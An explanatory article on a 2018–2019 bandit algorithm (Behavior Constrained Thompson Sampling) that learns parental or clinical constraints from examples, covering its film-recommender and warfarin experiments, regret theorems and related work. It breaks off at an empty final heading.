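# Djallel Bouneffouf and colleagues on bandit algorithms that learn ethical priorities from examples

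## Bandit algorithms and the 2018 film recommender that learned rules from examples

A recommender system is a program that chooses which films, articles or products to show a person. Many of these systems learn from reactions, so if a viewer rates a film highly, the program offers more films like it. This method goes wrong when somebody other than the viewer has a legitimate say. A twelve-year-old may love horror films that a parent does not want the service to offer, and each high rating from the child leads the program to offer more horror. Collecting more ratings does not help, because they accurately record what the child likes but leave out the parent's objection.

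In 2018 and 2019 the computer scientists Avinash Balakrishnan, Djallel Bouneffouf, Nicholas Mattei and Francesca Rossi developed a film recommender that learns both what a parent allows and what a child likes. The parent first gives it examples of suitable and unsuitable films. It then learns from the child's ratings and weighs both when it recommends a film. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (2018) describes the working version they showed that July at IJCAI, an international conference on artificial intelligence. Their 2019 paper for the AAAI conference, *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, added theorems and experiments, and an article in the IBM Journal of Research and Development followed later that year.

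The authors call the parent's kind of rule a behavioral constraint, meaning a limit on which actions are acceptable in a given context, regardless of the reward. Besides films, Balakrishnan and colleagues' AAAI paper mentions a doctor who wants a diagnosis support system to withhold a drug that typically works, out of concern for the patient's quality of life.

### How a bandit algorithm learns

Researchers model repeated choices of this sort as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each available action is an arm. Playing an arm yields a reward, such as a viewer's rating of a film, but the rewards that the other arms would have given remain unknown.

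Suppose a service can offer a child either a cartoon or a horror film each evening, and the reward is 1 if the child likes it and 0 if not. The service has offered the cartoon ten times, and the child liked it seven times. It has offered the horror film twice, and the child liked it once. The cartoon has the higher average reward, 0.7 against 0.5, but two evenings are little evidence, and the horror film may well be the better choice. Offering the horror film again to find out is called exploration, and offering the cartoon because it has the better record is called exploitation. A program that only exploits can settle permanently on the worse film, while one that only explores never uses what it has learned.

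Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, handles this trade-off with random draws. For each arm, the program keeps a probability distribution over the arm's possible true average rewards. Each evening it draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. The cartoon has a longer record, so its draws mostly land between about 0.5 and 0.8, while the horror film's can land almost anywhere. If tonight's draws are 0.66 for the cartoon and 0.81 for the horror film, the program plays the horror film, then uses the child's reaction to shift and narrow that film's distribution. Films that keep failing soon drop out, successful ones win more of the draws, and the program explores less as its uncertainty shrinks.

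The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost by comparison with always making the best choice. Over T rounds it is

R(T) = Σ [r\*(t) − r(t)], summed from t = 1 to T,

where r\*(t) is the best reward available in round t and r(t) is the reward that the program obtained. If the child in fact likes the horror film nine times in ten and the cartoon seven times in ten, every cartoon evening costs 0.2 on average, and ten of them cost 2. By this measure a service that sticks to cartoons for the child's sake is just a poor performer, and a better algorithm gets to the horror film sooner. So improving the algorithm makes the parent's problem worse, unless something outside the reward holds it back.

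Most real services also have some information about the situation before they choose, such as the viewer's age or the film's genre. These features make up the context. In a contextual bandit problem, the program receives the features, picks one arm, and learns only that arm's reward. Balakrishnan and colleagues built on a contextual form of Thompson sampling that Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal published in 2013. This method assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each arm, and it randomly draws values for those weights.

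The film demonstration reversed the usual roles of films and users. Each film was a context, described by its genres, and each user was an arm. The program received a film and chose whom to recommend it to. A user's weights represent that user's tastes. If a user has weights of 0.5 for horror and 0.2 for comedy, a horror comedy scores 0.7 for that user.

### The four authors

In the preprint of the AAAI paper, Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) all listed IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, as their address, with Rossi on leave from the University of Padova. Mattei had moved to Tulane University in New Orleans by the time the paper appeared. He now co-directs a centre for community-engaged AI there, according to Tulane University's *Nicholas Mattei*.

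Bouneffouf, the second author on all three publications, is the group's bandit specialist. *Djallel Bouneffouf*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists a French doctorate from 2013, a period at Orange Labs and many papers on bandits and recommendation. One of them, from 2017, is about a learner that can observe only a few features of the context before choosing. His more recent work includes methods for aligning language models with moral values that depend on context. Fordham University's *Djallel, Bouneffouf* lists about a decade at IBM, in the United States and Ireland.

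Shortly before the IJCAI demonstration, the journalist Ben Dickson reported in VentureBeat that Rossi led the team and that it worked with the MIT Media Lab. His article quotes Rossi and Mattei.

### The system shown in Stockholm

The recommender learns in two stages, using the same kind of bandit algorithm in both. In the first stage, before the child uses the system, the reward is a verdict from the "teaching agent", here the parent, on whether a recommendation is acceptable. From these verdicts the program builds a constrained policy, a set of weights for predicting whether the parent would approve of a recommendation. In the second stage, the reward is the child's rating, and the program builds a second set of weights for what the child enjoys. The constrained policy does not change during this stage. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the program receives no further verdicts, since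 the parent may not be there to give them.

For each choice the program combines the two predictions. A setting that the papers call σ_online, the reward weight, fixes their shares: at 0 the program follows only the learned constraints, and at 1 only the child's ratings. On screen this was a slider. Visitors to the demonstration could move it, add examples of their own to the teaching set, and see which features of a film had counted most, either for enjoyment or for the constraint. (The AAAI paper names the algorithm behind all this Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, or BCTS.)

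A slider is less strict than a ban. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish hard constraints, which a machine must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch to pursue other goals. At any setting above 0 the parent's rule is soft, because a film that the child is sure to love can score high enough to be recommended despite the parent's disapproval. Even at 0, the program follows its own estimate of the rule, which may be wrong.

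Who controls the slider also matters, because a child who can reach it can turn off the parents' restrictions. In Dickson's account for VentureBeat, the parents control it. The demonstration paper gives control to the system designer in one place and to "the user" in another. In a real household, these could be three people with different interests.

The authors built the demonstration from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, without involving parents or children. They took the top 1,000 users and films and assigned ages to the users in proportion to the US census. They then wrote a table of which genres suited each age group and generated the "parent's" examples from it. A film with several genres was excluded if the table ruled out any one of them. The teaching stage used 200 films, with varying numbers of examples, to imitate a parent who answers a few questions when setting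 up an account.

The authors reported that the program could learn such constraints well enough to break them very rarely or never. The experiment is a fair test of whether a bandit can recover a hidden rule from examples, but the rule was a small grid of ages and genres that a parent could have typed in directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would learn the kind of judgment that motivates it, where a parent recognizes an unsuitable film on sight but couldn't say in advance what makes it unsuitable.

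### Why examples and not written rules

Mattei argued for learning from examples in the same VentureBeat article. Earlier attempts to put ethical rules into recommenders mostly relied on fixed lists of things to avoid, such as news outlets or categories. Mattei agreed that an explicit rule set is easy to define, but said that with vast amounts of online material "you can't always write down exactly all the rules". A parent might accept violence in a war film but object to much less of it in a thriller. Writing out that preference as rules would soon produce a list of exceptions, whereas the parent could judge twenty example films in a few minutes.

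Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines' decisions, takes its standard vocabulary from Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), who divided the possible strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid in *Artificial Morality*. Wallach (2007) explains the first two in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*. In a top-down approach, designers use an ethical theory or code, such as utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's laws for robots, to control how the system evaluates its options. In a bottom-up approach, they create an environment in which the system explores courses of action and earns rewards for praiseworthy ones. In the AAAI paper, Balakrishnan and colleagues classify their recommender as bottom-up, an approach they describe as teaching a machine right and wrong by example.

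The recommender is a bottom-up system, though a much more modest one than Wallach had in mind. For Wallach, the moral goal of such a system is something like an ideal to be discovered. The recommender only learns to copy one parent's standard, and it treats that parent's verdicts as correct.

Written rules have well-known problems. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) point out that if a machine must follow a rule strictly, its designers have to amend the rule for every exception, until it becomes extremely long. Rules can also conflict, and ranking them in advance is hard. Wallach notes that Asimov based many stories on conflicts among just three laws.

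Learning from examples has its own problems, which are common in machine learning. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a system may learn the wrong rule, or fail to extend the right one to cases unlike its training data, and that the labels have to be consistent. A tired parent who approves a film on Monday and rejects its sequel on Friday may not be labelling consistently. Allen and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2006, asking why training should be more reliable with machines when bringing up children is an unreliable way of producing moral adults.

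*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that top-down systems are generally easier to verify, because programmers have long experience of proving things about explicit symbolic rules, whereas a purely learned system offers only probabilistic assurances. A parent who writes "no horror" can read the rule back, but one who supplies examples has to infer what the program learned from its behavior. The highlighted features in the demonstration help somewhat, since they show which genres the program associates with disapproval.

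None of this settles the question in general, and two of the recommender's authors, Rossi and Mattei, did not think it should. Their *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) presents the recommender as a typical bottom-up system and describes alongside it a top-down system they had also worked on. The top-down system writes both a person's preferences and the ethical priorities as conditional statements, such as "if the car is a convertible, prefer red". It then measures the distance between the two sets and looks for a compromise when that distance exceeds a threshold. Rossi and Mattei want designers to be able to mix the approaches, for example by using written rules for the ethical boundary and learned preferences inside it. They also admit that nobody yet knew how to compare a rule with a learned policy. For films, the mixture seems a sensible baseline for judging any learned system, because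 a parent could write down the few absolute bans and leave the rest to examples.

The four authors could fairly claim the combination with bandits as new. Researchers had already studied bandits with constraints, but their programs knew the constraint from the start, often as a budget that each play reduced. Balakrishnan and colleagues found no earlier method for a program that has only examples of the constraint and gets no feedback on it once it is running.

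### When users set their own rules

A parent can set limits for a child, or a doctor for a patient, but most online activity involves only one person. Someone who wants a healthier news feed would have to be both the teaching agent and the viewer whose clicks supply the reward, and Mattei conceded to VentureBeat that the approach is weaker in this case. Users might tell a system that they want more variety or less time on their phones, then later move the slider back. As Mattei said of such wishes, "if you can express them, you can also override them."

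Another limitation of the 2018 system is that it judged recommendations one at a time. Mattei's two examples, variety and time spent, are properties of a whole evening's use, and no single recommendation violates them. Rossi told VentureBeat that the team planned to extend the work to constraints on sequences of actions. Dickson connected this plan with filter bubbles and compulsive phone-checking, where the harm comes from repeating individually harmless steps.

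To address the problem of overriding, Dickson suggested that users could choose a friend or family member to set and control the rules, as some technology executives had tried. This would restore the arrangement the authors designed the system for, in which one person teaches and another watches. It would work only as long as the friend or relative kept control of the slider.

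## The algorithm presented at AAAI in January 2019

The slider in the Stockholm demonstration sets one number in a short algorithm called Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS). Balakrishnan and colleagues presented the full algorithm at the AAAI conference in January 2019, with formulas for its two learning stages and proofs of two bounds on its regret.

### How the program learns from one answer

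Both stages use a linear model, in which an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the features. With the context as a list c of d numbers, such as a film's genres marked 1 or 0, and arm k's weights as a list μₖ, this sum is

E[rₖ | c] = μₖ · c.

The program has to estimate the weights. For each arm it keeps a d × d matrix Bₖ, which records the features it has seen when playing that arm, and a list gₖ, which records the rewards that came with them. Bₖ starts as the identity matrix and gₖ as zeros. When the program plays arm k in context c and receives reward r, it makes three updates:

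Bₖ ← Bₖ + c cᵀ

gₖ ← gₖ + r c

μ̂ₖ = Bₖ⁻¹ gₖ

Here μ̂ₖ is the program's current estimate of the weights. To choose its next arm, the program draws a list of weights μ̃ₖ for each arm from a normal distribution centred on μ̂ₖ, with covariance v²Bₖ⁻¹. The constant v controls how widely the draws scatter.

As a simple example, suppose the arm is a twelve-year-old user and the only feature is horror. B starts at 1 and g at 0. If the child likes the first horror film, for a reward of 1, B becomes 2 and g becomes 1, so the estimate is 1/2. A second success raises it to 2/3, and a failure on the third film lowers it to 2/4. Over these three films, the variance of the draws falls from v² to v²/4. Starting B at 1 has the same effect as counting an imaginary film that the child disliked, which lowers the estimate until real evidence outweighs it.

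### Teaching and recommending

The teaching phase lasts N rounds. In each round, the teaching agent supplies a context, the algorithm chooses an arm, and the teaching agent labels that choice 1 if it is allowed or 0 if it is not. The algorithm uses this label in its updates instead of the reward. The resulting constrained policy has its own estimates μ̂ᵉₖ and matrices B̂ₖ.

Bouneffouf and colleagues tried two ways of picking arms during teaching, Thompson sampling and random selection. Thompson sampling favors arms likely to earn high rewards, which in this phase means the parent's approval. The program therefore soon stops testing choices that it predicts the parent will refuse, while random selection keeps testing both those the parent would approve and those the parent would refuse.

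The recommendation phase lasts T rounds, each with four steps:

1. The program observes the context c.
2. For every arm, it draws reward weights μ̃ₖ from what it has learned about rewards, and permission weights μ̃ᵉₖ from the constrained policy.
3. It plays the arm with the highest value of σ (μ̃ₖ · c) + (1 − σ)(μ̃ᵉₖ · c), where σ is the reward weight.
4. It observes the reward and updates its reward estimate for that arm. The constrained policy stays as it was.

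The random draws for permission are hard to justify in this phase. In ordinary Thompson sampling, an unusually high draw leads the program to try an arm, and the outcome corrects the estimate. Here a high permission draw also leads the program to try the arm, but the program gets no verdict on whether the arm was permitted. The matrix B̂ₖ never grows, so the draws scatter as widely in the ten-thousandth round as in the first, and the program can keep making the same mistake, even at σ = 0. Using the average estimate μ̂ᵉₖ instead of a draw would remove the noise without any loss of learning, because the program can't learn about the constraint in this phase.

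The linear model also limits which rules the program can learn. In the film demonstration, one banned genre was enough to exclude a film. Suppose a parent allows comedies but refuses both horror films and horror comedies. Only weights of 1 for comedy and 0 for horror exactly match the verdicts on comedies and horror films, but they give a horror comedy a score of 1, the same as an allowed film. With many examples of all three kinds in equal numbers, the best-fitting weights are 2/3 for comedy and −1/3 for horror. A comedy then scores 0.67, a horror comedy 0.33 and a horror film −0.33. This order is sensible, but the horror comedy gets partial approval that the parent never gave.

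### When reward outweighs permission

Suppose the program must choose between two users for a horror film. Arm A is a twelve-year-old who would love it, with an estimated reward of 0.9 and an estimated permission of 0.1. Arm B is an adult who would quite like it, with an estimated reward of 0.5 and an estimated permission of 0.95. Ignoring the randomness of the draws, A scores 0.9σ + 0.1(1 − σ) and B scores 0.5σ + 0.95(1 − σ).

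| Reward weight σ | Score of A (child) | Score of B (adult) | Program recommends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.950 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.838 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.725 | B |
| 0.68 | 0.644 | 0.644 | tie |
| 0.75 | 0.700 | 0.613 | A |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | A |

The adult gets the film until σ passes 0.68, and after that the child does. The parent's verdict hasn't changed, but the rule is soft in the sense that the child's extra enjoyment, 0.4, can now count for more than the 0.85 difference in permission.

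How easily reward can override the rule depends on how clearly the program has learned it. If the program knew every permission exactly, as 0 or 1, and every reward lay between 0 and 1, a forbidden arm could score at most σ, while a permitted one would score at least 1 − σ. Any setting below 0.5 would then be as strict as a ban, provided at least one permitted arm was available. But if sparse examples left the child's permission at 0.45 and the adult's at 0.55, with the same rewards as before, the child would get the film as soon as σ passed 0.2. A parent who left the slider at 0.25 would get strict protection where examples were plentiful and little where they were sparse, and couldn't tell from the slider which applied.

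### What the two theorems cover

Balakrishnan and colleagues proved two upper bounds on regret, which differ in what they count as the best choice. Both build on a bound for ordinary contextual Thompson sampling, which the authors credit to Agrawal and Goyal's *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012) and print as

G(T) = (dγ/z) · √(T^(z+1)) · (ln(T) · d) · ln(1/γ).

Here γ is the probability that the bound fails, and z is a constant between 0 and 1. For z = 0.5, the main factor is T to the power 0.75, so, ignoring the logarithm, sixteen times as many rounds lead to only about eight times the regret. This growth is sublinear, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

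In Theorem 1 the best choice is the arm with the highest expected reward, whatever the teaching agent thinks of it. With probability 1 − γ,

R(T) ≤ σ · G(T) + (1 − σ) · c_max · T · ‖μ̃\*_max + μᵉ_min‖,

where c_max is the size of the largest context, μ̃\* stands for the true reward weights, μᵉ for the constrained policy, and ‖·‖ for the length of a list of weights. The second term grows in proportion to T. Given the comparison, some growth of this kind is unavoidable. With σ below 0.68, the program sends the horror film to the adult and gives up a reward of 0.4. After a thousand such films its regret is 400, and it will go on rising for as long as the program respects the parent's wishes.

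The plus sign inside the norm is odd. Balakrishnan and colleagues remark that the theorem gives back the ordinary bound if the constrained policy and the optimal reward policy are close. That would be true of a difference between the two, which vanishes when they are equal, but the sum of two equal lists of weights is twice as long as either. The mismatch arises in the proof in their preprint, which uses the difference until the last step and then replaces it with a sum of the largest weights. (The theorem has "min" where the proof has "max".) A sum can be a valid upper limit on a difference, but it is a loose one, and it does not give back the ordinary bound when the policies are close. Even with a minus sign, the favourable case would be one where the parent approves of what the child enjoys, and the constraint has little effect there.

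Theorem 2 changes the comparison. The best choice is now the arm that maximizes a mixture of true reward and true permission, with an optimal reward weight σ\*. The bound becomes

R(T) ≤ max(σ\*, σ) · G(T) + max(1 − σ\*, 1 − σ) · G(N).

This is sublinear in both the number of recommendations T and the number of teaching examples N. Recommending the film to the adult no longer counts as a loss when the ideal program would also recommend it. This is a fairer standard for a system with two aims, but the proof establishes less than the formula suggests.

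One gap concerns the constraint. The proof adds up the constrained policy's errors over the N teaching rounds, but those errors cause losses during the T rounds that follow. Because the policy stays frozen, a mistake left over from teaching can cause a loss in every later round, and the total then grows in proportion to T. The other gap concerns the slider. Suppose σ\* is 0.5, the designer has chosen 0.75, and the program's estimates are perfect. The ideal program sends the horror film to the adult, for a mixed score of 0.725, while BCTS sends it to the child, which scores only 0.5 by the same measure. BCTS loses 0.225 every time such a film comes in, and over enough rounds the total exceeds any sublinear bound. The theorem can therefore hold only where σ leads to the same choices as σ\* and the teaching has left no errors that cause such losses. The authors don't say how a designer would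 find σ\*.

The factor γ in G(T) is probably a copying error. It would make the bound smaller as the required certainty rises, because γ · ln(1/γ) falls from 0.23 at γ = 0.1 to 0.007 at γ = 0.001. The 2014 revision of Agrawal and Goyal's paper doesn't include this factor. Their bound grows like d^(3/2) · √T, with logarithmic terms that rise as the permitted chance of failure falls. The factor doesn't affect how regret grows over time.

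Neither theorem gives a limit on behavioral error, the number of times the program breaks a constraint after its training. If σ and σ\* are both 0.75, the ideal program sends the horror film to the child. BCTS can match it, with zero regret, and still go against the parent every time. Behavioral error matters most to a parent or a doctor, but Bouneffouf and his colleagues measured it only in experiments.

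Their printed definition of behavioral error is also inconsistent. They define it as the sum of the constraint signals rᵉ over the recommendation phase, where they say rᵉ shows whether a choice *violates* the constraint. In the teaching phase, they say rᵉ shows whether the teaching agent *allows* the choice. Only the teaching-phase meaning fits the algorithm, which favours arms with high predicted rᵉ. But under that meaning the sum counts obedient choices, so a program that always obeyed the constraint would have an error of T. Summing 1 − rᵉ instead would fix the definition.

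### Bandits that know their limits or see their costs

Researchers have proved firmer guarantees for bandits that know their limits in advance, see what each choice costs, or both.

In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013), Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins studied programs that use up limited resources, as a shop does when it tests prices on a fixed stock. Each play brings a reward and consumes some amount of each resource. The program is given its budgets and, after every play, the amounts consumed. It stops once a budget runs out. A designer could treat forbidden films as a resource with a budget of, say, three. But the program would need feedback after each recommendation on whether the film was forbidden, and only the parent, who is absent, could provide that feedback.

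Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits*, developed a Thompson sampling algorithm for this setting with a selection rule much like the one in BCTS. It draws estimates of reward and consumption for each arm, then plays the arm with the highest reward after subtracting weighted consumption. The main difference is that it adjusts the weight on each resource after every round, so a resource counts for more when consumption runs ahead of the budget. In BCTS, a person sets σ and it stays fixed, and the program has no way of detecting that it is breaking the rule too often.

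*Conservative bandits* protect an existing level of reward. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Wu, Shariff and colleagues imagined a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but must not fall more than 10 percent below its current revenue at any time. Suppose the current page earns 0.5 per visit. Each visit it serves earns 0.05 more than the required 0.45, so after nine visits the surplus is just large enough to risk one visit on a new page that might earn nothing. Before each trial, the program checks whether the surplus is large enough, using a pessimistic estimate of what the new page will earn, and uses the old page if it isn't. Wu and colleagues proved that the revenue stays within the limit throughout with high probability. This method adds a term to the regret, whereas building up the whole surplus before exploring multiplies the regret. Deb and colleagues proved a similar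 guarantee for Thompson sampling with contexts.

This guarantee wouldn't help the parent, because it protects the total reward, and a horror film that the child loves raises that total. Balakrishnan and colleagues made the same objection, writing that they wanted their agent "to not exploit certain arms at all", but their own selection rule doesn't ensure this either. The pessimistic check would still be worth borrowing. Applied to permission, it would score each choice by the lowest permission that the examples support, so a kind of film the parent had never judged would start out off limits.

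A method from Facebook comes closer to a rule about individual choices. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) wanted to raise the quality of video uploads without making them less reliable. In each round their program predicts the reliability of every option, discards those that fall too far below the current policy, and picks the remaining option with the highest predicted quality. With a minimum permission of 0.5, the same filter would remove the twelve-year-old from the possible recipients, however much the child would enjoy the film. In simulations, prediction errors still let some violations through, but the program measures reliability after every upload and can correct itself. Daulton and colleagues also tested a version of an earlier algorithm that applied the limit only to the running total. With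 looser limits, that version broke the limit for individual choices more than 40 percent of the time.

A designer could combine this filter with BCTS's teaching phase, since both use a predicted score for each option. The program still could not correct its constraint estimates after teaching, but high predicted enjoyment would no longer justify an exception to the constraints.

In *Ethical Bandits*, a later paper by Rombach, Liberali and Li (2025), the firm chooses a principle for dividing the limited space on a web page among groups with different tastes. A utilitarian firm maximizes total benefit, an egalitarian one protects the worst-off group, and a proportional rule lies between them. The program learns what each group likes, but it does not learn the principle from examples.

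Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, ask people which trade-offs they want. Their example is a hypothetical public programme that gives people rides to court hearings, since missing one can lead to jail. Paying for the rides that do the most good per dollar favours people who live near the courthouse. With data from Santa Clara County in California and a budget of $50,000, they estimated that this approach would spend an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. Under a strict rule of equal spending, more people would miss court because longer rides use up the budget. They asked 297 Americans to choose among five possible compromises in a simplified version of the problem with Black and White clients. Most would accept somewhat fewer court appearances in return for more spending on Black clients, but their preferred balance varied widely,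 even within each political party. A contextual bandit can then use preferences like these to learn whom to offer rides within a fixed budget.

These answers include information missing from a teaching agent's verdicts. When a parent rejects a horror film, the program learns that the parent disapproves, but not how much enjoyment, if any, would make up for it. Setting σ in BCTS requires that exchange rate, which Bouneffouf and colleagues leave to the designer. A survey like the one by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could supply it where people accept a trade-off between the two aims. A filter would better suit a parent who wants no exceptions.

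## What the film and warfarin experiments found

The evidence on how often the program breaks a constraint comes from two experiments that Balakrishnan and colleagues reported at AAAI in 2019. The program recommended films in one and chose doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in the other. The researchers counted behavioral errors and measured average regret per choice. For comparison, they ran a constraint mask, a program that is given the true constraints and never breaks them but still has to learn the rewards.

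### Films

The film data came from MovieLens, as in Stockholm, but this time the authors used only the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 most-rated films. Even these users hadn't rated every film, so the authors predicted the missing ratings from other users' ratings, which means some of the rewards are estimates.

Bouneffouf and colleagues also made up the users' ages. The collection contains no demographic information, according to the *ml 20m README* (2016) from GroupLens, which runs MovieLens. As before, the researchers assigned ages at random and used a table of genres and age bands to decide which films each user could receive.

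In each run, the program learned the constraint from 200 films and then made 50,000 recommendations of other films to the same 100 users. The authors averaged five runs, each with a different set of 200 teaching films. They varied the number of teaching examples from 5,000 to 100,000, and chose the users for those examples either by Thompson sampling or at random. With random teaching and 100,000 examples, the results were:

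| Program | Average regret | Behavioral error | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint mask | 0.229 | 0 | 0% |
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0.0 | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 4.6 | 0.01% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212.0 | 0.4% |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,416.6 | 4.8% |
| σ = 1 | 0.181 | 27,654.2 | 55% |

A program that followed rewards alone broke the constraint in more than half of its choices. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.75 removed over 90 percent of these errors without raising regret. This is not very surprising, because the program had 100 users to choose from. If it could not send a film to one person, it could usually find someone else who would like the film about as much. Random ages made this easier, because the users whom the table barred from a film had no special liking for it.

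At σ = 0.5 the program's regret was 0.036 lower than the mask's. Breaking the constraint can't explain this gap. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so 212 violations in 50,000 choices could improve the average by at most 0.004. The permission scores may have steered the program towards a smaller group of users, whose tastes it then learned sooner. Chance also plays a part. The mask needs no teaching, so the number of examples cannot affect it, yet its regret varied between 0.207 and 0.229 across the film experiments. The paper gives no measure of this spread. The program's lead at σ = 0.25 (0.222 against 0.229) is too small to count as a win, especially as the mask had the lower regret in all four experiments with fewer random examples.

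The program learns separate weights for each user, so 100,000 examples amount to about 1,000 parental verdicts per user. The smallest experiment used about 50 per user, which a patient parent could give in an evening. With those 50, the program at σ = 0 made 177.2 errors, or one in every 280 recommendations. With 100 per user, it made 32.2 errors. These results are better evidence for the method than the near-perfect ones at 100,000 examples, although *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* imagined a parent who answers only "a few queries".

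### Why random teaching beat Thompson sampling

The authors wrote that they were surprised to find random teaching more effective. At σ = 0, the errors were:

| Teaching examples | Thompson sampling | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 787.4 | 177.2 |
| 10,000 | 296.0 | 32.2 |
| 50,000 | 322.2 | 1.0 |
| 75,000 | 224.2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 489.0 | 0.0 |

Earlier theory gives a reason to expect this. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compared a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a test of face creams. Every wrong treatment harms a patient, so the medical researchers should limit losses during the trial. The cream manufacturer only needs to know at the end which formula to sell, and testing a poor formula does no more harm than testing a good one. Bubeck and colleagues proved that these aims conflict: the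 stronger an algorithm's guarantee against losses during testing, the lower the limit on how good its final choice can be. Trying all the arms equally often is a good benchmark when there are many rounds, but with fewer rounds an algorithm that limits its losses can still do better.

Teaching resembles the face cream test, because a refused suggestion does the child no harm. Thompson sampling nevertheless treats each refusal as a loss to avoid. For example, according to the 2016 paper *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification*, once Thompson sampling assigns a 95 percent probability to one arm being the best, it tries another only about once in 20 rounds.

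Suppose one of the 100 users is an adult who may receive every genre. Thompson sampling soon sends most of the teaching films to this adult and a few others like him, so it collects few verdicts about anyone else. Its permission weights for the other users stay uncertain, and a high random draw occasionally ranks one of them first for a film they may not receive. The program cannot correct these mistakes because it gets no verdicts during recommendation. Extra teaching examples go mostly to the same few adults, which would explain why the errors did not fall steadily.

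Deshmukh, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Simple Regret Minimization for Contextual Bandits*, studied the same arrangement, with feedback on every choice at first and none afterwards. In tests on choosing between magnetic sensors on a spacecraft, their algorithm for the first phase did considerably better than algorithms that limit losses throughout. According to *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026), balancing exploration with exploitation can also slow down learning when only the later performance matters. Random selection is therefore a sensible minimum for a teaching phase, and a designer could probably do better by choosing the examples that reveal most about the rule.

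### Warfarin

The right dose of warfarin varies up to tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke, and too much to internal bleeding. Bastani and Bayati (2015), in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, tested bandit algorithms on the records of patients whose doctors had found the correct dose by adjusting it. A low dose was right for 33 percent of them, a medium dose for 54 percent and a high dose for 13 percent. Such records are unusually good for testing because researchers can score any dose an algorithm picks, whereas most medical data don't show how a patient would have fared on a different treatment.

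Balakrishnan and colleagues, who cite this work, used the same three dose levels as arms and described each patient by 39 features, such as age, sex and interacting drugs. They made up the constraint. They gave patients two additional features at random and supposed that warfarin would seriously reduce the quality of life of anyone with both. For these patients, the program was supposed to choose a fourth arm, "no dose". It made 20,000 choices. With random teaching and 100,000 examples, the results were:

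| Program | Average regret | Behavioral error |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint mask | 0.526 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.755 | 143.0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.525 | 169.8 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.392 | 4,151.4 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.367 | 4,997.2 |
| σ = 1 | 0.367 | 5,114.0 |

Some arithmetic explains most of these figures. A program that follows only rewards gains nothing by withholding a dose, so it prescribes to practically everyone and breaks the constraint once for each patient with both features. Its 5,114 errors suggest that about a quarter of the patients had both, as they would if each feature depended on a coin toss. If a correct dose earns 1 and any other choice 0, its regret of 0.367 means that it got the dose wrong for about 37 percent of patients. (Always prescribing the medium dose, as doctors did at first according to Bastani and Bayati, would be wrong for 46 percent.) A program that doses equally well but obeys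 the constraint loses the full reward for a quarter of the patients and 0.367 on average for the rest:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.367 = 0.525.

This is almost exactly the regret of the mask, and of BCTS at σ = 0.25. Learning the constraint from examples therefore added no measurable regret, and the extra regret came from following it. Even that extra regret depends on the measure, which counts withholding warfarin from someone it would harm as a loss. The same arithmetic works at σ = 0, where the program has no information about the right dose. A random pick among three doses is wrong two times in three, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75.

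The slider is much riskier to set for warfarin than for films. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the error rate among patients with both features from about 3 percent to about 80 percent. With films, a program at σ = 0.5 could obey the constraint and still get a good reward from another user, but for a patient with both features, it can get a reward only by breaking the constraint. A setting that is safe in one application may therefore be unsafe in another. In their September 2018 preprint, Balakrishnan and colleagues described the warfarin constraints as orthogonal to the rewards, but they corrected this to overlapping in the AAAI version.

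With 100,000 examples, Thompson sampling had a small advantage in teaching the warfarin rule when the program considered only what was permitted, with 85.6 errors against 143.0. At σ = 0.25, however, it did much worse, with 4,713.6 errors against 169.8. More teaching increased its errors, which had numbered only 1,488 with 5,000 examples. The authors mention the small advantage but don't discuss the failure at σ = 0.25.

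The likely cause is that Thompson sampling learns which choice is best without learning by how much. Once it has found that "no dose" is the better choice for patients with both features, it rarely gives them a dose. Nearly all the verdicts it then receives on doses are for patients with one feature or neither, and those are all approvals. In a linear model, approvals for patients with either feature alone also raise the dose estimate for patients with both, and it can end up only just below the estimate for "no dose". At σ = 0 that small difference is enough for the algorithm to choose "no dose", but at σ = 0.25 the expected reward for a correct dose easily outweighs it.

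### Where the text and the tables disagree

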